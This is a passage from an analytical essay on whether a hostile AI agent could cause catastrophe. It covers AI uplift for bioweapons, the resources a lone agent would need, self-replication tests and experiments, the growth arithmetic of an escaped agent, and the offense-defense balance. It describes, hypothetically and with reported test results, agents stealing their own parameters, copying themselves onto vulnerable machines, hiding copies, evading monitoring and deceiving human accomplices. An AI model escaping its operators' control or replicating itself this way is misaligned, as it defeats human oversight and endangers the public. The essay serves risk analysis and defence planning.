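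Aum Shinrikyo is a rare case of a group that seemed to have everything it needed to make biological weapons. The cult had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and a fortune commonly estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. It spent years trying, but its attempts to produce botulinum toxin, a deadly bacterial poison, failed. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building, but they had grown a strain used to vaccinate animals, and nobody is known to have caught the disease.

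The cult had more success with the nerve agent sarin, which it used to kill eight people in Matsumoto in 1994. But it never got its large sarin factory to work properly. For the attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, its members hurriedly made an impure batch, carried it onto the trains in plastic bags and pierced the bags with umbrellas. They could have killed far more people if they had been able to make and spread pure sarin in quantity.

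Some of these failures came from a lack of knowledge. A competent adviser could have told the cult that its anthrax was harmless. Others came from a lack of practical skill in tasks such as keeping a chemical plant running or turning a liquid into a fine mist. How much AI would have helped Aum depends on which kind of failure mattered more, and on whether written advice can replace practice.

### Does AI supply the missing skill?

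Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups, one that could use large language models and one that had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that represent the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The investigators did not know who was in which group, and they had registered their analysis plan in advance.

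In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it, a difference of about one person (four versus five). The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain those differences too.

The trial is good evidence that the models of the time did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about whether they gave a small benefit. So few participants in either group succeeded that the results are compatible with AI making a novice more than twice as likely to complete the sequence, or much less likely.

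The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are already old. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores 8 points higher than GPT-5, released in August 2025. A newer model might give better instructions or notice more of a beginner's mistakes. The participants were also novices, whereas Aum had scientists who were stuck on particular problems. An adviser might be more useful to people like them, but the trial did not test that.

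Hacking differs from biology because an agent can do the work itself, as in AISI's simulated attacks, instead of guiding a beginner through lab work. Success in those simulations shows that AI can replace much of the human skill in hacking, whereas as of mid-2025 it had not replaced hands-on laboratory skill in biology. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, so this success does not prove that an agent could bring down a well-protected hospital.

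The comparison with human criminals also assumes that a person supplies the intent and AI supplies the skill. An agent that is hostile because of its own goals or a fault already has both. It lacks only the means, and may have to depend on people for some of these, such as a laboratory or someone willing to work in one.

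## What resources a single agent would need

An agent with the intent and skill to do serious harm still needs the means. Sotos divides every threat into a *central system*, which has some degree of intelligence and makes the decisions, and the *peripheral systems* through which it acts on the world, such as nuclear weapons or a laboratory. He also counts words as a peripheral system, because they can move people to act.

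Sotos thinks the danger lies in an intelligence's peripheral systems, the means by which it acts on the world. Snakes have tiny brains, but their bites kill about 100,000 people a year. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he killed a million people in 1937 and 1938 through the Soviet security services, which he could not have done in Switzerland. Even a malicious intelligence cannot hurt anybody if it can neither communicate nor move anything. This is partly why Sotos thinks a superintelligence would only add one to the number of actors who can already end civilisation, since at first it would have only the weapons that already exist.

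Stalin's career also shows how a central system can acquire new peripheral systems. In the early 1920s he was one of several leading Bolsheviks, and he gained control of the state largely through appointments and alliances. An agent that can only send messages today may therefore control much more in a year.

### Waiting for physical things

Sotos imagines a machine that becomes superintelligent in minutes and immediately thinks of a perfect plan. If the plan requires seven billion doses of a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus, or radio transmitters every thousand feet across the world, the machine has to wait for them, however intelligent it is. Sotos calls this wait a "vulnerability window", during which people can still stop the plan. This is his reply to Bostrom, who expects a superintelligence to foresee and evade every human defence. Even if Bostrom is right about a machine that has everything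 its plan requires, the machine may be easy to defeat while it is still collecting those resources.

The length of the window depends on the harm. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who wrote Scientific American's article on human extinction, studied with two colleagues how an AI might kill everyone. One of the few methods they thought could work was making the planet too hot to live on, which would take a few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases. That is less than the mass of plastic people make each year, but an agent would still need a large chemical industry and a way to evade international monitoring. There may be no window for an attack on a hospital's computers, because it requires no new physical object.

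A window also helps only if somebody is watching. An agent that places small orders through ordinary companies may look like any other customer until it has everything it needs. It can also get people to do the physical work. Sotos discusses a scenario of Bostrom's in which a superintelligence designs a deadly microbe, and human accomplices, some of whom it has deceived, obtain the supplies and make it.

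A superintelligence might also invent a weapon nobody has thought of, which can be harder to defend against. But it would have to build the first one with existing tools and materials, so a new weapon can also take longer to make.

### What a lone agent has to obtain

Vermeer's team identified four things an AI would need to exterminate humanity: the goal of doing so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people. The team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail.

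The last requirement is much harder for software to meet than the others. Computers need electricity, repairs and new chips, all of which depend on human workers. If an agent killed those workers before it could replace them with machines, its own computers would soon stop. This gives an agent that plans ahead a reason to wait, but it doesn't protect against an agent whose only goal is to shut down a country's hospitals, or one that is indifferent to its own survival.

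For lesser harms, a lone agent mainly needs computing power, money, human helpers and physical access.

An instance normally runs on computers that somebody else pays for and can switch off. To escape that control, it needs other computers to run on and a copy of its own parameters. An instance of an open-weight model can download them. The parameters of a closed model are on its developer's computers, and an instance that works for a customer would have to steal them. If it cannot steal them, it can still do harm where it is, but only until the developer shuts it down.

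Money can buy computing power and labour. An agent might earn it, steal it or already have permission to spend it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents carry out transactions instead of only reading information. A company that uses such a tool may give an agent control of money that would be hard to steal.

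Human helpers can provide an AI with physical labor, a legal identity and access to buildings. Bengio thinks people might work for an AI without knowing it. AISI found that a small open model trained specifically to persuade could rival larger and more expensive models at changing people's political attitudes. Persuading someone to commit a serious crime is much harder than changing their political opinions, so this finding is only weak evidence that an AI could recruit accomplices.

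Each accomplice also adds a risk of exposure. If every person who knows about a plan independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reports it is 60% with ten people and 8% with fifty. An agent can reduce this risk by giving each person a small task that looks innocent, but then it has to organise people who do not understand what they are doing, and their mistakes may be hard to foresee.

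An AI would not need a person to gain access to physical equipment that is online. Sotos contrasts nuclear weapons with the systems that produce and move food, water and energy. The United States spent decades on safeguards against an unauthorised nuclear launch, and so far they have worked. Many of the civilian systems are connected to the internet without comparable safeguards. He recommends that defenders assume the worst about the central AI system and concentrate on limiting what it could reach, so that even a machine with Stalin's intentions would be constrained, as Stalin would have been in a country like Switzerland.

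### Can an AI system copy itself?

If an agent can copy itself to other computers without help, its owner can no longer stop it by switching off one machine. AISI measures the skills this requires with a set of tests called *RepliBench*. The tests cover obtaining the model's parameters and computing power, starting a copy on it, and keeping that copy running.

On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and had trouble with the later ones. AISI concluded that they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where an agent would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model had only one attempt and a 60% chance at each of four stages, it would have a 13% chance of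 completing all four. AISI had also seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate unless someone asked it to.

In May 2026, the research group Palisade reported that models had broken into computers and copied themselves in a controlled network. tportal's *AI modeli sami provaljivali u računala i širili se bez ljudske pomoći*, a Croatian news report on the experiment, gives the success rates. A large open-weight Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, made a working copy of itself in 19% of attempts, and a smaller Qwen model did so in 33%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could not copy themselves because their parameters are not public. The researchers told them to install a Qwen model instead, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in 81%.

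A model with a low success rate can still spread if it can try again. In the epidemic formula, if each copy makes one attempt with a 33% chance of success, R is 0.33 and one original leads to about 1.5 copies, including the original. If each copy makes four attempts, R is 1.3 and the number can keep growing.

In one run, a Qwen model copied itself onto computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in two hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. The researchers stopped it after three steps of about 54 minutes each. If every copy made another every 54 minutes, there would be more than a million within 18 hours. But they would need a million computers that were poorly protected and powerful enough to run the model. The researchers had supplied the vulnerable computers in the experiment, and elsewhere the shortage of suitable machines would probably limit growth long before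 the speed of copying did.

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, thinks the world is quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* also quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert outside the study, who compares the test environments to "soft jelly". He expects the results to look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring, and points out that ordinary malicious software has copied itself for decades. AI models are also so large that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable.

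In October 2026, Anthropic warned that cheap, freely available models may be months away from spreading by themselves across devices such as smart televisions and ovens (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The company's tests do not show that they can do this yet. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests with some of the security steps removed, and that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could replicate but struggled to complete all of it.

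An agent faces a trade-off between staying hidden and being capable. A model small enough to run on a television is easy to overlook but far less capable than the leading models. A model that could plan a complicated attack needs expensive chips, and their owners usually notice if somebody else is using them. Many small copies might work together, but they would not necessarily plan as well as one capable model. So far, researchers have learned more from tests about whether a model can spread than about what it could do afterwards.

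### Does a small agent stay small?

An agent that escapes and finds enough computing power to survive would still have only a tiny fraction of the world's resources, and others may have AI systems just as capable. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano examines a reason to think this fraction would stay tiny, which is that people with aligned AI can copy any good method a hostile AI finds for gaining influence. If the hostile AI makes money by trading shares, for example, an aligned AI can trade in the same way and earn profits for its owner.

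Suppose hostile AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99% and are divided into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, for any strategy the AI could use, each group has a similar strategy that gains a similar amount of influence. All 100 parties then have the same prospects, so people as a whole should expect to keep 99% of the influence over the future. Christiano takes this symmetry argument from another researcher, Jessica Taylor. The influence has to be *flexible*, meaning that people can decide later what to use it for, because they do not yet know what they will want in the long run.

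Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true. He considers it a good enough approximation to use as a starting point, and lists 11 ways it could fail. These matter most for a contest with a small hostile agent:

- People may be unable to build a very capable AI that does what they want. They then cannot copy the strategy of using one. Christiano thinks this is the most important failure.
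- People are physically vulnerable. An AI that does not need them alive can threaten them with a plague, though it depends on machines that people can attack.
- People can change their minds under pressure or manipulation. If an aligned AI does whatever its owner wants, an enemy can redirect it by persuading the owner. Simple ideologies may also be easier to spread than complicated human values.
- A minority can make threats that a majority cannot copy. If 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99% gain nothing by threatening the same.
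- An agent that does not care whether the world survives can take risks that others refuse.
- Agents whose goals are easy to state may find it easier to form an efficient alliance, while people remain divided.
- People have other uses for their resources. If they spend a tenth of them on influencing the future and the AI spends everything, an AI that starts with 1% ends up with about 9% of the influence.

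The others concern human values that change between generations, institutions that pursue their own ends, and the possibility that civilisations like ours exist in computer simulations.

Wei Dai, another researcher, doubts that an obedient AI can compete in this way. In the discussion below the essay, he argues that an AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, and that people may be unable to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answers that he means broad instructions, such as "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control", and that the AI would know as much as its rivals about which resources are useful. They disagree about how much people can delegate without losing control. The hostile agent has an advantage if a person has to understand and approve every move the aligned AI makes. Approving only the general aim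 lets the aligned AI keep up, but makes a mistake in its alignment much more dangerous.

The assumption also concerns shares of influence, so it does not rule out harm from sabotage. If a hostile agent shuts down a hospital, an aligned AI's ability to do the same does not help anyone. A small agent can stay small and still cause serious harm if the attack takes few resources. Copying helps mainly against lasting control, and Christiano notes that even there a large majority can sometimes just stop the minority.

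### When growth matters more than size

If others do not copy the hostile agent's strategy, it can grow faster than they do. How long it takes to catch up depends on its starting share and on the difference between the growth rates. Let R be the rest of the world's computing power divided by the agent's, let a be the time in years in which the agent doubles its computing power, and let b be the same for the rest. The agent matches the rest after

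log₂(R) ÷ (1/a − 1/b)

years, as long as a is smaller than b. The first part is the number of times the agent has to double relative to the rest. The second is how many of those relative doublings it achieves each year.

Suppose an agent has one ten-thousandth of the world's computing power, and its computing power doubles every six months while the rest of the world's doubles every ten. To match the rest of the world, the agent needs to double about 13.3 more times than the rest does. It doubles twice a year and the rest doubles 1.2 times, so it gains 0.8 doublings a year and needs about 17 years. If it doubled every three months, it would gain 2.8 a year and need about five years. All of these figures are assumptions, and in the table the rest always doubles every ten months.

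| Agent's starting share | Agent doubles every | Time to match the rest |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 6 months | 8.3 years |
| One thousandth | 6 months | 12.5 years |
| One ten-thousandth | 6 months | 16.6 years |
| One ten-thousandth | 3 months | 4.7 years |
| One millionth | 3 months | 7.1 years |
| One ten-thousandth | 9 months | 100 years |
| One ten-thousandth | 10 months | Never |

An agent that starts with a millionth of the world's computing power and doubles every three months catches up sooner than one that starts with a hundredth and doubles every six. A lasting growth advantage therefore matters more than starting size or a one-off gain. If the agent in the 17-year example could increase its computing power tenfold overnight, it would save about four years.

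The table also shows how copying can limit the agent's share. If the rest of the world adopts the agent's methods after a year and then grows as fast as the agent, the agent's share stops rising. With a doubling time of three months, the share would by then have risen from 0.01% to about 0.07%. If the rest of the world never adopts the methods, it eventually loses its lead.

An agent would probably struggle to sustain such growth for long. To double every three months for 4.7 years, it would have to increase its computing power about 500,000-fold. If it paid for this from its profits and chip prices stayed the same, it would need 16 times as many chips at the end of each year as at the beginning, and very few honest businesses grow that fast. Stealing computing power can be faster at first, but the agent would run out of targets. If 1% of the world's computing power is poorly protected, an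 agent that relies on theft would reach that limit after about two and a half years and then have to grow some other way.

Slow growth also gives people more time to find the agent. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that somebody discovers it and removes every copy. The agent then has a 32% chance of lasting the 4.7 years it needs in the faster case, and less than a 2% chance of lasting the 16.6 years in the slower one. The monthly chance would probably rise as the agent grew, since it is harder to hide in thousands of data centres than in one. But an agent that hides many separate copies may be much harder to remove completely than this calculation assumes.

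### Is there room for a newcomer?

Some people expect a hostile agent's growth advantage to disappear as harmless AI systems spread through the economy. At present, a very capable agent could find plenty of profitable work that no AI does yet. Once millions of harmless systems do that work, a newcomer would have to compete with systems that are just as capable and already have the customers, data and chips. On this view, the first AI systems to multiply rapidly would use up the opportunities for fast growth, and a single hostile agent that appeared later would be outnumbered and have few resources.

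The obvious reply is that harmless systems compete only in the legal part of the economy, which leaves fraud, extortion and theft open to a hostile agent. These crimes can be very profitable. For example, a hostile agent could take money from a bank without offering a better service than the bank's own AI.

But human criminals already compete for these niches, and some will have AI systems of their own. Banks will also use their systems to detect theft. A crowded economy may therefore slow an illegal business as well as a legal one, especially once it is large enough to attract attention. How much depends on how well those systems protect the banks' assets, since greater wealth alone does not prevent theft.

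The claim is also about a later stage of development. While companies are still introducing AI, there may be many jobs and much computing power that capable systems have not yet taken over, and many old machines that nobody protects. A hostile agent that appears during those years could grow while these resources are still available. Later, automated factories would give it more to seize, for the reason Carlsmith gave.

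## Whether the harmless majority can stop a dangerous agent

Many people who accept that some AI systems will be hostile expect harmless systems to stop the hostile ones. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said so to TIME's Billy Perrigo in a 2024 interview. LeCun thought nobody would want to build or buy an AI with a drive to dominate. Perrigo asked what would happen if a person with that drive gave it to an AI. LeCun replied that if a system behaved badly, by design or by mistake, there would be "smarter, good AIs taking them down", just as there are police and armies.

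This objection can hold even if AI is not safe by nature. If ten agents in a million are dangerous, there are about 100,000 harmless agents for each dangerous one. The harmless agents and their owners would also have most of the money and computing power, could work openly with the authorities, and could copy any good strategy that a hostile agent found. If they could reliably stop hostile agents, the premise about defence would be false, and the argument from a few harmful agents would fail even if hostile agents were certain to exist.

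Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if anyone could download a powerful model. LeCun pointed out that many Americans own very powerful weapons although the police have a legal monopoly. When Perrigo asked whether that was going well, LeCun said guns were a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI.

The example of guns supports the objection only weakly. One gunman, like one bad driver, can do only limited harm. The police also catch many murderers only after they have killed, which is too late if a single attack can kill a million people. LeCun also assumes that the good systems will be smarter. If everybody has the same models, defenders will need an advantage in numbers, preparation or access to the systems they protect.

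A harmless majority helps only if it acts, and no agent in OpenAI's 2026 swarm is known to have tried to stop the others. An agent that books flights will not defend a hospital unless someone assigns it that task and gives it access to the hospital's network.

### Making the world harder to attack

In a July 2025 essay responding to the *AI 2027* forecast, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described how such a defence might work. In one of the forecast's endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases and then triggers them with a chemical spray, killing most people within hours. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast, reprinted the essay and answered it point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025).

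Buterin objects that the leading AI in the story gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though scientists in the same story cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put filters and sensors in buildings.

He gives rough figures for what this could do against an airborne disease. Cleaner air might reduce transmission fourfold, instant infection tests threefold, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together they would reduce it 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). Somebody with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. Dividing by 18 gives an R of 0.83 in the epidemic formula, so one case would lead to about six in total before the outbreak died out. But if cleaner air reduced transmission only twofold, R would be 1.7 and the disease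 would keep spreading. The conclusion depends heavily on how well each measure works and how many buildings have it.

Buterin does not expect a clean victory for humanity. He thinks that a high chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already has a comfortable position from attacking at all. He also names three conditions for success:

- the hostile AI must not control all the bodies responsible for physical security;
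- it must not be able to hack every country's or city's defences at once;
- it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare.

He is optimistic about defending against hacking in the long run, because developers can use the same AI as attackers to find flaws in a program before releasing it. Part of his evidence is a decline in flaws per thousand lines of code, but he took this trend from a survey by an AI research tool, so it deserves little weight. To protect people from manipulation, he wants them to have a loyal AI on their own devices. Its advice might help them resist a very intelligent persuader, even if the AI is slightly less intelligent than the persuader.

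Buterin would rather protect potential victims than hunt down every attacker, an approach he calls "armor the sheep", because a surveillance system powerful enough to catch every attacker could become a weapon if a hostile AI took it over. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is preferable but doubts that it is always possible. He points out that societies deal with murder by hunting murderers because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible.

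Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour strengthening possible targets, though they expect much slower change than *AI 2027* does. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that a model often lacks the information to identify a harmful request. A persuasive email, for example, could be an advertisement or part of a fraud. The essay therefore argues that the main defences have to come later, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training. These would also help against an AI that attacked because of its own goals.

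Narayanan and Kapoor call their policy *resilience*, which means acting before a shock so that harm is less likely to follow and less severe if it does. They contrast it with *nonproliferation*, which tries to limit how many people have powerful AI. Nonproliferation can fail at a single point, for example if a thief publishes a model's parameters. It also leaves many companies dependent on the same few models, and so exposed to the same flaws. Similarly, in the 2000s, malicious programs called worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

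They leave military AI out of their analysis. They concede that open models and competition between developers, which would spread defensive tools, could also make a superintelligence harder to control. They still cautiously recommend these measures, and want governments to be ready to change course.

### When the best systems are on the wrong side

Kokotajlo's main reply to Buterin is that somebody has to supply the wearable devices and air filters. In *AI 2027*, the most capable systems are all misaligned and have driven their rivals out of business or merged with them. These systems could fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would work. Abram Demski, another commenter, adds that even hundreds of competing companies might not help if they trained their systems with similar methods and data, because the defenders could then share the attackers' flaws.

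Tom Davidson, who is more hopeful, suggests that human experts could list promising defences themselves and compare their list with the AI's. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be grounds for suspicion. People could also offer one misaligned AI a reward for informing on the others. Lukas Finnveden doubts that people would credibly offer enough, and expects very capable AI systems to find ways to communicate and divide the gains among themselves.

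These replies are strong against Buterin, but they do not apply directly to the argument from a few harmful agents, in which most systems are harmless. Kokotajlo says it may be acceptable for less powerful systems to be misaligned, as long as the most powerful ones are not. His replies become relevant if one hostile system gets far ahead. Buterin said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that even a small lead will widen if AI improves faster than exponentially.

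Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could destroy humanity, concludes that defensive AI does not automatically stay ahead of harmful AI. His example is that some users developed delusions in conversation with chatbots. He asks where the AI is that can talk people out of them, and why nobody built it beforehand. One example cannot show how often defenders fall behind, but it shows that a defence may be missing even when many harmless systems exist.

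### Would people let good AI defend them?

Bengio agrees that AI could help detect new diseases, fraud and hacking. But people would need safe AI first, and he thinks this requires much more research. He would not rely on defensive AI alone, and he notes that society built its protections, such as those against crime, to deal with humans. It is unclear how well they would work against something more intelligent.

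A safe system might not get the chance to defend anybody. Steven Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that good AGIs could lose to bad ones because attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust a good AGI with enough power and resources, and those in charge may be unwilling to use it aggressively. For example, a company's AI might report that a foreign laboratory is about to release a dangerous system, and that the only sure way to stop it is to disable the laboratory's computers. To act, the company's directors would have to commit a crime, and perhaps start a war, based only on the AI's report.

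They would have good reason to hesitate, because even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when hostile agents are rare. Suppose ten agents in ten million are hostile, and a defensive AI correctly identifies 99% of hostile agents and 99% of harmless ones. It will catch about ten hostile agents and wrongly flag about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 10,000 is correct. Investigators could use the flags to decide which agents to examine, but nobody could sensibly let the AI destroy every agent it flagged.

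Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or general resilience would solve these problems. The options he sees as possible are extreme:

- forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI;
- relying on friendly AGIs that would defend people without accepting human correction;
- building an enormous defence after an AGI has already caused a catastrophe.

Byrnes thinks it unlikely that anybody will carry them out. He is much more pessimistic about resilience than Narayanan and Kapoor, partly because he sets a higher standard. He wants to protect the world from every AGI that escapes control, whereas a filter that halves the deaths in an epidemic would count as a success for resilience.

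Defenders also have to obey the law. The people who run a defensive AI are responsible for what it does, and its powers depend on who they are. A security company can protect its clients' computers but generally cannot break into anyone else's. The police can usually act only after someone has broken a law, and only in their own country. An army can act abroad, but it risks starting a war. A hostile agent, meanwhile, can steal money, lie and run on any computer it can break into. If it gained power only through legal purchases and persuasion, the police might have no grounds to stop it.

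But acting within the law also helps defenders. A court can order a data centre to switch off its machines, a bank can freeze an account, and the public will often help if the authorities ask. Governments could also give defensive AI wider powers, although those powers would be dangerous in the wrong hands. An attack on a hospital is illegal from the first break-in, so defenders can legally act against it. The law mostly just slows them down, especially when the attacker's computers are abroad.

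### Three layers and five fields

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that hacking favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. One argument for defenders is that attackers have to get through all the defences, and one for attackers is that they need only one success. Both can be true, because an attacker may face several defences in a row and also have several targets to choose from.

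Suppose a hospital has three layers of defence, and each stops 90% of the attacks that reach it. The share that gets through all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Now suppose a hostile agent can do serious harm in any of five fields, such as hacking, biology, manipulation, physical sabotage and financial crime. If each field's defences succeed 99% of the time, all five hold with a probability of 0.99^5, or 95%. About 5% of the attackers who try all five will therefore succeed in at least one. In 100 such attempts, the chance of at least one success is

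1 − 0.99^500

which is about 99%.

This is the arithmetic behind the *single-field argument*. If an attacker can take over by winning in one field, good defences in the others do not prevent the takeover. The reasoning is valid, but the condition is hard to meet. For example, an agent that brings down a power grid has not taken over a country whose army and police still function. Far more fields meet the condition if the harm is mass casualties rather than takeover.

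Layers can also protect each field. If all five fields had the hospital's three layers, only 0.5% of attackers who tried every field would succeed, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would fall to 39%.

All these figures assume that the defences fail independently. The hospital result is too optimistic if the layers share a weakness, for example because they run on the same AI model. Suppose each layer still stops 90% of attacks, but half of its failures come from a flaw common to all three. About 5% of attacks then get through, 50 times as many as before.

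Correlation between fields instead lowers the share of attackers who succeed. If the same 1% of attackers can succeed in every field and the rest in none, only 1% succeed, not 5%. Repeated attempts may also be correlated. A hundred attacks by copies of one agent may all fail for the same reason, so they do not give it a hundred independent chances.

Attackers also don't necessarily get unlimited tries. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of success each time it tries all five fields, and a 20% chance of being found and disabled after each failure. Its chance of ever succeeding is about 20%. If 100 different agents each try once, disabling those that fail doesn't stop the others from trying, but defenders can still learn from the failures. If the first attacker had a 5% chance of success and each failure reduced the next attacker's chance by a tenth, the chance that any attacker succeeded would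 be only 40%, even in an endless series. A cautious agent might give defenders nothing to learn from by waiting until it was confident of succeeding on its first try.

### What happens when both sides invest more

AI may give attackers and defenders more of the same abilities. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe showed in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that equal improvements may not cancel out. In their simple models of ground invasions and hacking, extra investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For instance, an invader can slip through gaps in the defender's line when both armies are small, but there may be no gaps left once both are large enough.

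A simplified example shows how this can happen in hacking. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability q. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds it and the defender doesn't, which has a probability of q × (1 − q). The chance that it has at least one usable flaw is therefore

1 − (1 − q × (1 − q))^10

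| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

The attacker and defender are equally skilled in every row. When both are poor at finding flaws, better tools make an attack more likely to succeed, because the defender usually misses what the attacker finds. When both are very good, the defender removes nearly every flaw the attacker could have used.

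So Buterin may be right that software will eventually favour defenders, but the transition could still be dangerous. It is hard to say which row describes a real hospital or power company. The example also assumes that the defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds. If it leaves a tenth of them unrepaired, the attacker's chance in the 99% row rises from 9% to 68%. New software may also introduce flaws faster than anybody removes the old ones.

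### Does the balance ever change much?

Optimists can point to a long history of attackers and defenders adapting to one another. The journalist Derek Thompson reports that Narayanan and Kapoor consider such contests normal for a new technology, as with guns and armour or locks and lockpicks. In 2023 the writer Maxwell Tabarrok made the stronger claim that the balance between offence and defence rarely changes. He pointed out that death rates in war have risen and fallen since 1400 without a clear long-term trend, although weapons have changed enormously. This is probably because both sides usually get the new technology.

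Death rates are a poor measure of the balance, however, because they also depend on what people decide to do. Nuclear weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people, and there is hardly any defence against a large attack. Death rates do not show this because no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation may restrain a government, but it would not restrain Bostrom's apocalyptic residual or an agent that does not care whether it survives.

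Some contests have also been very one-sided. In the sixteenth century, small Spanish forces overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with the help of local allies, better weapons and epidemics. A trend across six centuries does not rule out such defeats. And even if armies remain evenly matched, one person or small group may become able to do more damage, which matters more to the argument from a few harmful agents.

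A general answer may not exist. Lohn notes that, as a rule of thumb, an invading army needs to be three times as large as the defending one, whereas scholars lean towards the view that hacking favours attackers, though there is no consensus. Even within hacking, he doubts that a single measure of the balance between attack and defence is possible, because some people mean the cost of an attack, while others mean the damage it does or the chance that somebody will launch one. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, add that the same AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another.

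### Hacking and biology

Software gives defenders an unusual advantage, because a developer can find a flaw, repair it and send the repair to millions of computers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that tools for finding flaws have outperformed unaided people for years. Although anyone could use these tools for free, they became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

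When worms first spread across the internet, attackers had the upper hand for a time, and teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might again upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Companies may take years to reorganise their work around AI, but attackers do not have to wait for them. Kapoor and Narayanan think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. Lohn likewise notes that smaller organisations cannot afford large security teams or the most talented defenders.

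Defenders' speed matters as much as their skill. Suppose a new closed model, available at first only to defenders, finds a serious flaw in widely used software. If open-weight models reach the same ability four months later, about the lag that AISI measured for short hacking tasks, a power company that installs repairs within a month has three months to spare. A hospital that takes eight months is exposed for four, even though a repair was available.

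People can't be protected against a new disease as quickly as software can be updated. Scientists had the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, but regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines only about 11 months later. A disease can spread much faster than that. If infections doubled every three days from a single case, they would reach about a thousand after a month and a million after two. At that rate they would exceed the world's population after 100 days, although in reality the spread would slow as the disease ran out of people to infect. Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late for most people unless something else had slowed the disease.

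This is why Buterin puts so much weight on clean air, which works before anyone has identified the disease. But unlike software, filters can't be downloaded. Someone has to make them, install them in millions of buildings and replace them, and people can still infect one another in buildings without them. The table of flaws also fits biology less well, because finding more ways to harm the human body doesn't let anyone remove them, so the defender may never win even if both sides invest more.

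Defenders have more opportunities before a biological attack begins. An attacker has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master practical skills that are hard to learn from written instructions. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps in these controls. In a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, mid-2025 models did not clearly help novices, which suggests that the practical steps still stopped most beginners. These steps will be less of a barrier if AI gets better at teaching practical skills, or if automated laboratories do the work for customers without checking its purpose.

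A lone agent would find a cyberattack easier to start than a biological attack, but a successful biological attack would be harder to contain. Defenders need to find and install repairs quickly to protect hospitals and power grids from cyberattacks. To protect people from engineered diseases, they need controls on materials before an attack and protection that works during the weeks before a vaccine exists.

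People disagree about whether governments will do this in time. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson thinks AI is unusual because dangerous abilities can emerge that its developers did not expect, and he supports extraordinary measures to keep some products off the market. They reply that such restrictions may delay wide access to a dangerous ability by only a few months, because open-weight models are close behind. A few months would be valuable if defenders used them to repair their systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States government has done little to build resilience, even where both sides agree on what it should do.

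## Whether early failures would give warning

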